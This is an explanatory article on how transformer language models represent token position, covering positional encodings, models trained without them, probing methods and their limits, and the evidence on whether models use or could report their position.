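# How language models represent token position, and whether they could report it

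## What does it mean to read a token's position from a model's activations?

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind GPT and Llama, reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often use these numbers to estimate the token's position in the sequence, such as 12th or near 800th. They make the estimate with a small predictor that they train separately from the model. Accurate estimates show that the activations contain information about position. They don't show whether the model uses that information, or whether it relies on it when it tells a user "we are about two thousand tokens in."

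### One token on its way through a decoder

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. GPT-style models keep only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the decoder's arithmetic in full.

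If the text "the cat sat on the mat" has one token per word, the second "the" is the fifth token. The model starts by looking up the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table with one row for each item in its vocabulary. In the 2017 model d was 512, and in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. The first "the" gets the same row, so at this stage the two tokens have identical vectors.

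The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. The first is attention. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies every token's vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is the score of that key's token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head forms a weighted sum of the values:

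output at token i = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), over all j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. Before the softmax, the decoder sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. The second "the" can therefore attend to itself and the four tokens before it, but not to "mat".

After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, using two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Information therefore passes between tokens only through attention.

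Both steps add their result to the vector they started from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that whatever one layer writes into it persists unless a later layer deletes it. A token's hidden state after layer 10 is its embedding plus everything the first ten layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each vocabulary item, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

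### How a model gets position in the first place

Without the causal mask, shuffling the words around a token would not change its weighted sum, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that encoder models such as BERT, which have no causal mask, become bag-of-words models without positional information. In a decoder, the mask still distinguishes positions, since the first token can attend to one token and the fifth to five. Even so, designers have usually supplied position explicitly, through a positional encoding.

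The oldest method adds a position vector to the embedding before the first layer. In GPT-2 and GPT-3 these vectors are learned: training fills a second table with one row per position, and the input for token t is E(x_t) + p_t, in the notation of Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*. Such a table has a last row, and a token beyond it has no position vector at all. Vaswani and colleagues preferred a fixed formula, which fills each pair of coordinates with a sine and a cosine:

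sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)) and cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the position and i is the number of the pair. The first pair completes a cycle about every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes close to 63,000. Neighbouring tokens therefore differ mostly in the fast coordinates, while the slow ones distinguish distant regions of a text. Learned and sinusoidal vectors gave nearly identical translation results. The hope was that the formula would also work on texts longer than any in training. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) tested this and found that a language model with sinusoidal vectors worked for only a few dozen extra tokens.

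ALiBi (attention with linear biases) leaves the embeddings alone and changes the attention scores instead. It subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from the score between their query and key, where m is a constant that differs between heads. With eight heads, m ranges from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a key 100 tokens back, the head with the largest m subtracts 50 from the score, which reduces the key's weight to almost zero. The head with the smallest m subtracts about 0.4, so the key keeps roughly two thirds of the weight it would have had next to the query, before softmax normalization. T5 also adjusts scores by distance, but it learns a number for each distance instead of using a linear penalty.

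Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, also works on the scores. In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) split each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treat each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation preserves the lengths and changes the angle by (m − n)θ, so position affects the score only through the difference m − n. As the research group EleutherAI explains in a 2021 post on rotary embeddings, shifting the query and key by the same amount therefore leaves their score unchanged. For example, a query at position 10 and a key at position 7 score the same as they would at 1,010 and 1,007, provided that the vectors before rotation are the same. Each pair of coordinates has its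 own θ, ranging from fast to slow rotation, much as in the sinusoidal scheme. The Llama models use RoPE, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformer architectures.

The remaining option is to give the model no positional encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues call such a transformer NoPE, while Haviv, Ram and colleagues call it NoPos in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). As that title indicates, the activations still contain information about position.

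What it means to read position from activations depends on where position enters the model. Learned and sinusoidal vectors put it directly into the hidden state, where it is one of the terms in the running sum from the first layer on. A researcher who finds it there has at first found only what the designers added. ALiBi, the T5 bias and RoPE act inside attention, on the match between queries and keys, and leave the values untouched. Since a head returns a weighted sum of values, Press and colleagues conclude that the layer outputs of such models contain "no explicit position information". This does not rule out position information that a predictor could work out, because position still affects the attention weights, which determine how much each value contributes to the sum that goes into the hidden state.

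### Probes

Such a predictor is a probe. To build one, a researcher runs many texts through a model whose weights stay frozen, stores the hidden state of each token at some layer together with the token's true position, and trains the probe to predict the second from the first. The test comes on texts that played no part in the training. The simplest kind is linear:

predicted position = w·h + b

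Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The largest model Haviv and colleagues studied had 1.3 billion parameters and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe for it would consist of 2,049 numbers. Such a probe can compute very little by itself. If it succeeds, position increases at a roughly steady rate along a single direction in the space of hidden states.

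Haviv and colleagues used a more powerful probe than a linear one, a two-layer neural network with a nonlinear step (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). They trained one for each layer of the model to choose among 1,024 possible positions, 0 to 1,023. Such a network can calculate position from features that don't encode it directly. Suppose the coordinates of h are positive or negative at random and shrink in size as the text goes on. Any weighted sum of them averages out to zero at every position, so a linear probe learns nothing. But two ReLU units can compute the absolute size of a coordinate, and the network can estimate the token's position from these sizes. The hidden state then does contain information about position, but the probe performs part of the computation needed to extract it. Compared with a nonlinear probe, a linear probe therefore gives better evidence of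 how a model represents position when it succeeds, but weaker evidence that the information is absent when it fails.

### How good is a good estimate?

The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average distance in tokens between predicted and true position, which is hard to interpret without the length of the text. Always predicting the midpoint, without using the hidden state, gives an average error of a quarter of the length. On inputs of 512 tokens, the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 256 and average 128. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives this figure as the baseline for its experiments. On inputs of 1,024 tokens the baseline is 256, so an error of 100 tokens is poor on the shorter inputs but respectable on the longer ones. Random guessing has a larger average error, a third of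 the length, so a probe looks better when compared with random guesses than with the midpoint.

Some studies give R² instead, the share of the variance in position that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean position)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always answers with the midpoint, and it can be negative for a bad probe on new texts. An advantage of R² is that it does not grow with the length of the text, but this can also make it misleading. If positions are spread evenly, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 15 tokens on 512-token inputs, but nearly 2,900 tokens on a context of 100,000. With that larger error, a probe could distinguish the first tenth of a long document from the second quite well, but would be useless for distinguishing one sentence from the next.

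### Position in what?

"Position" can refer to several quantities, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. Absolute position is the token's index from the start of the context, which in a chat includes any instructions that precede the user's first message. Relative position is the distance between two tokens, so it fits more naturally into an attention score, which is computed for a pair of tokens, than into the hidden state of one token. A token's distance from the first token equals its absolute position if counting starts at zero, and is one less if counting starts at one. A model that can measure distances and recognise the first token could therefore, in principle, compute absolute position.

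Another quantity is position within a unit, such as the number of characters since the last line break. Unlike absolute position, this count resets to zero with every new line. A model might also represent the amount of output still to come, which the text so far does not determine. When a model is 200 tokens into an answer, the remaining length depends on tokens it has yet to generate, so any internal signal for it would be something like a forecast. These quantities are also correlated to some extent in ordinary data. Tokens deep in an answer tend to be near its end, so absolute position alone can account for part of a probe's score on remaining length, unless the researcher controls for it.

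### Decodable, used, reportable

Position is decodable if an outside probe can read it from the hidden states more accurately than the baseline. It is used if changing it alone would change what the model does. It is reportable if it can affect what the model says about its own position.

A probe can recover position from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. Chi and colleagues took a transformer with no positional encoding and random weights, froze it before any training, and fed it random vectors in place of text. A two-layer ReLU probe could still recover positions, and did so better as the number of transformer layers grew, even though the network had learned no task that could use them. It is harder to tell whether a trained model uses position. Haviv and colleagues took a trained model with no positional encoding, shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one,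 and saw the average prediction loss for that token rise from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The test does show that word order matters to the model's predictions, but shuffling also breaks up phrases and syntax, so the loss would rise even if the model relied only on which words are next to each other. To show that a model uses the absolute index a probe reads, one would have to change that index in the hidden state, leave the text as it is, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

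A model may also use position without being able to report it. An early attention head might use position to locate the previous token without any of that information reaching the top layer, which produces the model's words. For the model to answer "how many tokens have we used?" from its internal count, that count has to reach the hidden state from which the model generates the answer, in a form that the last layers can turn into a numeral. There is little obvious reason for training on next-token prediction to develop such a path, since people seldom write down the token index of their own sentences.

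A model could report a token's position correctly without using its internal position signal. It could estimate the position from the number of messages and their rough length, or copy a token count that the surrounding software has printed into the context. Testing whether it uses the internal signal requires an experiment in which that signal and the clues in the text indicate different positions.

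## Can position be read from models given no positional encoding?

Position can be read from transformers trained without positional encodings, at least in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters where every layer can attend to all earlier tokens. Haviv and colleagues showed this in 2022 with probes on a model they had trained this way. The input to such a model contains nothing that distinguishes the 5th token from the 500th, so any position information in its hidden states must have arisen inside the network.

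### Early models without encodings

Before Haviv and colleagues, Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019) trained language models for speech recognition, some with sinusoidal encodings and some with none, in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 candidates, so lower is better. Removing the encodings lowered test perplexity from 66.1 to 63.4 in models with 12 layers, from 60.8 to 59.2 with 24, and from 57.7 to 56.8 with 42. They attributed this to each token being able to attend to more text than the one before it, which is itself a positional signal. However, the models processed one sentence at a time, and the average sentence had about 21 words, so the result is little evidence about locating a token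 among hundreds.

A few months later, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, proved that attention with a causal mask depends on token order. They showed that the weighted sum changes if a reordering swaps a token that the current one can attend to with a token that the mask hides. On WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, their model without encodings reached a perplexity of 30.92, marginally better than the 30.97 of a model with sinusoidal encodings. But a model with an encoding of their own design reached 24.28, so the near-tie may be due as much to the weakness of the sinusoidal encoding as to the strength of the model without one. In a translation experiment, removing encodings only from the decoder's self-attention lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 34.71 to 34.49. Removing them everywhere, including from the encoder,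 which has no causal mask, lowered it to 14.47.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, complains that later papers often credit the discovery to Haviv and colleagues, although practitioners had known of it since 2019. But in their 2022 paper, Haviv and colleagues also tried to recover a token's position from the hidden states, which neither of the 2019 papers had done.

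### How well the models predict text

Haviv and colleagues trained four versions of each model: one without encodings, one with learned position vectors, one with sinusoidal vectors and one with ALiBi. Their main experiments used the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text, from which they took a filtered sample of 21 billion tokens. The models followed the design of GPT-3, had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and read 1,024 tokens at a time. Their perplexities on held-out text were:

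| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

The model without encodings came last at every size, but never more than 0.11 behind the one with learned vectors. Its gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 in the smallest models to 0.59 in the largest. That gap widened with longer inputs, however, going from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048 for the largest model. Training lasted only 10,000 steps of 256,000 tokens, or about 2.6 billion tokens in total, so these results don't show how the versions would compare after the trillions of tokens that developers use today.

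The ranking was the same for a 247-million-parameter model trained on WikiText-103 with 512-token inputs, from 20.97 without encodings to 19.71 with ALiBi. Learned vectors, at 20.42, were again close to no encoding. Haviv and colleagues note that five earlier runs of a sinusoidal model on this corpus, which differed only in their random seeds, varied by as much as 0.9.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) offers a reason why models without positional encodings lag slightly. Language models commonly develop attention heads that focus on either the current token or the one just before it. At the start of training, the gradients that push a head towards either pattern are weaker without positional encoding, so these heads take longer to develop.

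ALiBi supplies only the distances between tokens, yet it had the best perplexity in every comparison, so good perplexity is not evidence that a model represents absolute position.

### What the probe found

Haviv and colleagues tested directly for absolute position by training a position classifier on each of the 24 layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. They scored the classifiers by mean absolute error.

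After the first layer of the model without encodings, the probe did no better than random guessing. Within four layers, it predicted position more accurately than a probe on the ALiBi model did. By the middle layers it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned vectors, even though that model is given every token's position. Accuracy fell in the final layers of all the models, which matters for whether a model could report its position, because its words come from the final layer. The predictions were less accurate for later tokens than for early ones.

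Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, the first layer of a NoPE model can recover absolute position, so chance-level accuracy after that layer reflects what training produced rather than a limit of using one layer. The attention weights in the 2019 speech-recognition models suggest an explanation. Irie and colleagues found that the first layer of a 24-layer model without encodings attended mainly to the current token, while the second and third layers spread attention roughly evenly over the text so far. A head that attends only to the current token gets no information about how many tokens precede it. The two groups trained different models on different text, so the connection is only plausible.

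More importantly, these probes were two-layer ReLU networks, which can partly compute position themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden states contain enough information to estimate position, but not that position lies along a single direction or that a linear probe could read it. No replication with strictly linear probes on a trained NoPE language model has turned up, though one may exist.

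*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports further probes on trained NoPE models, but they don't fill this gap. The models were small transformers trained on artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, and the probes were four-layer ReLU networks, more powerful than those of 2022. One result does bear on what the earlier probes might have used. In layers 2 to 6, probes given the whole attention output did better than probes given only its variance, which measures how spread out the numbers in the vector are. If these models do learn absolute position, its representation probably involves more than variance.

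### Removing the mask and shuffling the words

Haviv and colleagues suspected that the causal mask provided the position information, since it determines how many tokens each token can attend to. If so, a model without the mask should have no such information. They tested this with RoBERTa-style masked language models, which have no causal mask because they fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The models read 128 tokens at a time. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned encodings, 4.07 with sinusoidal encodings and 4.00 with ALiBi, but 147.18 with no encoding.

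The control changes the training task as well as the mask, and it measures prediction rather than what a probe can read. But without a causal mask or positional encodings, no probe could tell which of two occurrences of "the" came first. Both start with the same embedding and attend to the same tokens, so their hidden states are identical after every layer.

The shuffling test, in which the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, is less informative. It covered only 100 inputs to the model trained on WikiText-103, and breaking up neighbouring words would raise the loss even in a model that doesn't track position. Shuffling also doesn't change how many tokens come before each position, so if the model's 300th hidden state contained a count of 300, it could still contain that count afterwards.

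A model can also be sensitive to word order without computing any position index. Irie explains this with two sequences, a b c and b a c. At the third token, the first layer attends to the same three embeddings, so its output is the same for both sequences. But its output for a differs, because a can attend only to itself in a b c and to both b and itself in b a c. The second layer attends to these outputs, so it receives different information at the third token. The model can therefore distinguish the sequences without representing c as the third token. So the higher loss after shuffling does not show that the model's predictions depend on the absolute position that the probe decodes.

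### Current models with NoPE layers

Several developers have since removed positional encodings from some layers of large models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that omits RoPE from every fourth layer. In the developers' tests on models trained with 100 billion tokens, this improved performance on long contexts without harming it on short ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which accepts up to 10 million tokens, alternates between layers with RoPE and layers without positional encodings, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta calls this arrangement "a key innovation" (quoted in Lockwood, *llama 4*).

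Other models combine NoPE with sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes a trend towards using RoPE in the sliding-window layers and NoPE in the global layers, which attend to the whole preceding text, and gives Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity as examples.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and its context window as one million tokens. The model has no RoPE in any layer, and Raschka calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of to use NoPE throughout. Its configuration file, which the research firm SemiAnalysis quotes, also turns on a NoPE setting for the full-attention layers, which make up only 24 of the 93 layers. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced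 these 24 with a sparse form of attention and kept the other 69.

Those 69 layers make Kimi K3 quite different from the model that Haviv and colleagues probed. They use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Such a layer updates a fixed-size summary token by token instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so its output depends on the order in which tokens arrive. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear had a similar design, with 20 of these layers and seven global ones. *FG²-GDN* (2026) follows this design in its experiments and disables RoPE in the full-attention layers so that the linear-attention layers supply all the positional information. "No positional encoding" in Kimi K3 thus means no separate encoding, whereas in the 2022 model the causal mask was the only source of order.

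No probe for absolute position in SmolLM3, Llama 4 Scout or Kimi K3 has turned up. The closest evidence is from hybrid models, which alternate global NoPE layers with layers of another kind. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained by Puvvada and colleagues (2025) could predict absolute position in models with global NoPE attention in every layer, but not in hybrids with sliding-window layers. A hybrid's global layers still have a causal mask, so in principle the model could use them to count earlier tokens. Perhaps it doesn't learn to when the local layers already provide enough information about order.

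Dawes and colleagues trained hybrids of 120 million and 350 million parameters and found a signal of relative position instead. A simplified case shows how it arises. Suppose that a sliding-window layer averages equally over the last 128 tokens. For two tokens 100 places apart, the averages have 28 of their 128 terms in common, and the cosine similarity of the two outputs (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) is about 0.22. For neighbouring tokens it is about 0.99. In general, for a window of w tokens and a distance of d, it is

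similarity ≈ 1 − d/w, or 0 when d is greater than w

In a layer that averages over the whole preceding text, by contrast, the similarity at a distance of 100 tokens is about 0.95 near the 1,000th token and about 0.99 near the 8,000th, so nearby and more distant tokens become hard to distinguish as the text grows. In the trained hybrids, similarity between hidden states fell with distance, and more strongly than before training. Dawes and colleagues found the same kind of effect in hybrids with Kimi Delta Attention.

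The formula for the sliding window contains the distance between two tokens but not the index of either. Once the window is full, two tokens 100 places apart have the same similarity near the start of a long document as near its end. A hybrid could therefore use this signal to favour recent tokens without containing any information that a probe could use to estimate how far into the document a token is. Kimi K3 has more in common with these hybrids than with the 2022 model, so the earlier probe's success is weak evidence that one would work on Kimi K3.

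## How does causal masking let a model infer position?

In the model without position encodings that Haviv and colleagues probed, only the causal mask could distinguish one position from another. The mask limits an attention head to averaging over at most four values at the 4th token and 400 at the 400th. Each value counts for less as more go into the average, and a network can in principle use this to estimate a token's position. Researchers have described several ways of doing so, but it is less clear which of them trained models use.

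### What the mask changes

Without a mask or positional encodings, a transformer gives "dog" the same hidden states in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) gives the general theorem that, without any positional signal, reordering the input reorders the outputs in the same way and has no other effect.

A causal mask breaks this symmetry, because "dog" can attend to one word when it comes first and to three when it comes last. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes the mask's contribution to this changing number of attended tokens, and notes that the contribution disappears when attention runs in both directions. This fits the very high perplexity of the RoBERTa-style models without position encodings. Irie traces the idea of encoding order with an asymmetric mask back to Shen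 and colleagues in 2018, before GPT-2.

The mask alone is not enough, though. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head returns an average of the values, not their sum. If a text consisted of a single token repeated 100 times, the average would equal that token's value at every position. All 100 hidden states would be identical after every layer, and no probe could distinguish them. A standard head can therefore detect how many tokens it is averaging over only if the tokens differ. The linear transformers that Irie discusses omit the softmax and add the values up, so a head in such a model could give every token the value 1 and get the position as the sum.

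### Counting with one attention head

The simplest difference comes from a BOS (beginning of sequence) token, which many models place at the start of every input. Suppose that a head in the first layer attends equally to every token it can, and that its value is 1 for BOS and 0 for all other tokens. At token t, counting BOS as token 1, each attention weight is 1/t, so the head returns

(1/t) · 1 + (1/t) · 0 + … + (1/t) · 0 = 1/t

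The head's output at token t is 1/t, whatever the text is about, so it is 0.25 at the 4th token, 0.1 at the 10th and 0.01 at the 100th. The feed-forward network then has to recover t from 1/t. A weighted sum can't do this because the relationship is curved, but enough ReLU units can approximate the curve closely with straight segments over any fixed range of lengths. The head's output falls by 0.05 between tokens 4 and 5 but by only about 0.0001 between tokens 100 and 101, so numerical precision matters more as the text gets longer.

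Kazemnejad and colleagues use this counter to prove that the first layer of a NoPE model can recover absolute position. Their construction reserves three coordinates of the hidden state. The first is 1 in every embedding, and the head builds all its keys from it. The keys are therefore identical, so they get equal scores and equal attention whatever the query is. The second coordinate is 1 only for BOS and supplies the values. The third starts at zero, and the head writes 1/t into it. All other coordinates and heads can do anything that doesn't overwrite these three.

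The proof assumes a sufficiently wide feed-forward network and uses an earlier result to get around layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. It also needs BOS. Kazemnejad and colleagues say this is not a problem in practice, because the instructions at the start of a prompt can play the same role. That only works if the instructions contain a token that does not recur. If the marked token appeared a second time before token 100, the head would return 2/100 at that token, and the feed-forward network would convert this into position 50.

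Even with BOS, the counter is a limited substitute for an explicit encoding. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that a transformer can do more with absolute encodings than with an activation of 1/t. For example, a table of learned vectors can give tokens 100 and 101 completely different vectors, whereas the counter gives them 0.0100 and 0.0099.

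### From a count to distances

Once the hidden states contain absolute position, later layers can compute distances from it. This is the second theorem of Kazemnejad and colleagues, and it assumes that no later layer overwrites the count. From the second layer on, a head at token t can form a query that includes the entries 1 and −t. The key of an earlier token i can include the entries i and 1. In the dot product, these entries contribute

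1 · i + (−t) · 1 = −(t − i)

The rest of the score depends on content, so the total is a content term minus the distance between the tokens. The distance term is the same as the ALiBi penalty with m = 1. The feed-forward network could also write another function of t into the hidden state, which would allow more complicated rules.

The construction can't work in the first layer, because the keys there come from the embeddings, which contain no position. Irie's example of a b c and b a c showed that a single layer can determine how many tokens precede c, but not their order.

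Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. To see what training produces, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns across models of about 107 million parameters that they had trained with different position encodings. The test inputs were commands from the SCAN dataset, such as "jump twice and run left". For each two models they compared, they took the most similar pair of heads at each layer, one from each model, and measured how much their attention weights differed. The NoPE models were closest to models with the T5 bias, which depends only on the distance between tokens, and furthest from those with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE.

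"The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers" concludes that models without positional encodings (NoPE) learn something like a relative encoding in practice. Their hidden states could still contain a count. In the paper's second theorem, attention depends on distance precisely because each hidden state contains an absolute position. A mechanism that never computes a count could also produce similar attention patterns, so comparing the patterns can't show whether a model computes one.

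### Position in an untrained network

A network can reveal position even when its weights are random. Chi and colleagues showed this with a probe that could read positions from a frozen, untrained network, and they explain the result with a short calculation. Their network had 12 layers with 12 heads each and hidden states of d = 768 numbers, and it took 512 vectors at a time as input. They drew the weights and the input vectors at random with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.02, similar to the starting weights of GPT models. Because the inputs were random vectors instead of word embeddings, the probe could not exploit regularities in word order.

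The calculation follows a vector through the first attention step:

- Layer normalization rescales each input vector so that its coordinates have a variance of 1.
- Each coordinate of a value vector is a sum of d products of a random weight and a normalized input, so its variance is dσ², or about 0.31.
- The attention scores are all close to zero. Their variance is d²σ⁴/12, or about 0.008, so a typical score changes a token's weight by only about 9%. Each head therefore computes something close to a plain average.
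- At position m, the head averages m independent value vectors. This divides the variance by m, because independent random numbers partly cancel out.
- The output matrix multiplies the variance by dσ² again.

The result is

variance of the attention output at position m = d²σ⁴ / m

With these settings, the variance is 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the 10th and 0.00094 at the 100th. The standard deviation, which gives the typical size of a coordinate, falls from 0.31 to 0.097 to 0.031. A single token's vector has 768 coordinates, which is enough to estimate this size. Because the signs of the coordinates are random, the estimate requires a nonlinear probe, such as the ReLU network that Chi and colleagues used.

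The formula may also explain why Haviv and colleagues' probe was less accurate for later tokens. The variance falls steeply at first and then levels off, so later neighbouring positions are harder to distinguish. Without a causal mask, attention at every token would average over all L tokens in the input, so the variance would be the same at every position, d²σ⁴/L.

The calculation depends on the attention being nearly even. In simulations with σ = 0.2, ten times the usual value, the scores varied much more and the formula no longer fitted well, but the variance still fell with position.

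It also depends on the inputs being different from each other, which Chi and colleagues list as a limitation. Real text repeats words, and the values of repeated words don't cancel out. Suppose that two tokens picked at random from a text are identical 1% of the time. The variance in the first layer is then proportional to

1/m + 0.01 · (1 − 1/m)

Between the 100th and the 1,000th token, this falls only from about 0.020 to 0.011, whereas the original formula predicts a tenfold drop. On ordinary text, the variance of the first layer's attention output may therefore be a good indicator of position only for the first hundred tokens or so. This doesn't carry over to later layers, because two occurrences of "the" have different hidden states once attention has added information from their different contexts.

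### What layer normalization leaves

Layer normalization seems capable of removing this signal, because it gives every token's vector the same overall variance. The network applies it before each attention step and before the final output. If it acted on the attention output alone, it would remove the differences in size.

But the network first adds the attention output to the token's own input vector, whose variance is σ² = 0.0004 at every position. The sum has a variance of

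σ² + d²σ⁴ / m

The attention output accounts for over 99% of this total at the first position, about 70% at the 100th and about 32% at the 512th. Normalization makes the totals equal but doesn't change these proportions. A vector early in the sequence is therefore almost entirely attention output, while one near the end is mostly the token's own input.

A probe can distinguish the input vectors from the attention output because only the input vectors vary equally in all coordinates. The attention output has passed through fixed matrices, which happen to make some coordinates larger than others. If the matrices give a coordinate a variance 10% above the average, the formula that Chi and colleagues derive puts its variance after normalization at about 1.10 at the first position, 1.07 at the 100th and 1.03 at the 512th. The variance of a below-average coordinate rises towards 1 instead. These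 differences are slight, so a probe has to combine many coordinates to get a usable estimate of position.

Training could remove the effect, so Chi and colleagues also examined a trained NoPE model. It had 162 million parameters and was trained on 512-token inputs from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. In its lowest layer, attention was spread almost evenly and variance declined with position, much as in the untrained network. Higher layers didn't follow the formula. Chi and colleagues suggest that these layers rely more on meaning than on position, but they didn't test this.

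In the speech-recognition models of 2019, by contrast, attention was evenly spread only from the second layer on, so trained models seem to differ in which layers do the averaging. Chi and colleagues also only described the trained model's activations, and did not change the variance to see whether the predictions changed.

### Averages that share most of their terms

An average over the first 100 tokens has 99 terms in common with an average over the first 99, but only one with the value of the first token alone. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that models could work out positions from the similarities that result. If the values are unrelated to each other and the attention is even, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions m and n, where m is the earlier one, is

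√(m/n)

For the 100th token's output, this gives a similarity of about 0.995 to the 99th token's output and 0.71 to the 50th's. Unlike the similarity that sliding-window layers produce, it depends on the ratio of the two positions rather than their difference, so it contains information about absolute position. The similarity to the first token's output is 1/√n, which is 0.5 at the 4th token and 0.1 at the 100th. This is closely related to the BOS counter, since both measure how much of the first token is left in the average.

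To test whether real networks have this property, Zuo and colleagues devised an adjacency score. For each token, they compared pairs of positions up to and including its own, and counted how often the nearer position had the more similar vector. A score of 1 means similarity always falls with distance, and random vectors score about 0.5. They trained NoPE models with six layers and 10.6 million parameters on four tasks: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding a digit's index in a string, and working out how a string had been reordered.

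The token embeddings scored about 0.5 because they contain no positional information. In the untrained networks, the score rose to at least 0.97 after the first layer and stayed there. In the trained networks, it was 0.80–0.95 after the first layer, peaked at 0.96–0.99 in the second or third, and fell to 0.76–0.85 after the sixth. Zuo and colleagues interpret the decline as the model discarding positional information that its later layers no longer need. A network with unmasked attention did not show the pattern.

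They also scored variance in the same way, by how often it put two positions in the right order. The scores for the trained models were:

| Task | Layer 2, similarity | Layer 2, variance | Layer 6, similarity | Layer 6, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Indexing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ordering | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

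By the last layer, variance was close to useless for addition and slightly misleading for ordering, though on indexing it scored nearly the same as similarity. In the first layer, which the table leaves out, variance scored between 0.93 and 0.98 and did better than similarity on three of the four tasks. This agrees with what Chi and colleagues saw in the lowest layer of their trained model. Variance therefore seems to account well for what the first layer contains, but poorly for what the later layers contain.

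The probing results are weaker evidence for similarity than they seem. In almost all layers, Zuo and colleagues' probe predicted position best from the similarity between a token's vector and the last token's vector. But a causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to the last one, so a model could make this comparison only at the end of the input, not while computing the hidden states of earlier tokens. Every input in this experiment also had 32 tokens, so a token's distance from the end gave its position exactly.

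In the untrained networks, probes that received the whole vector performed worst. Zuo and colleagues conclude that these networks contain no absolute positional information, which seems to contradict Chi and colleagues. But variance can be calculated from the vector, so the vector must contain at least as much information as its variance. The probes probably failed to extract it. Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on only 1,600 sequences, using only the digits 5 to 9, and tested them on sequences using only 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000 steps on batches of 32 sequences of 512 vectors.

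Zuo and colleagues say that neither variance nor similarity is likely to fully explain how well their models did on tasks that depend on position. Neither feature allowed perfect predictions, but the models could reach 100% accuracy.

### A bias towards the start

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the mask doesn't provide a positional encoding and only makes models favour the beginning of a sequence.

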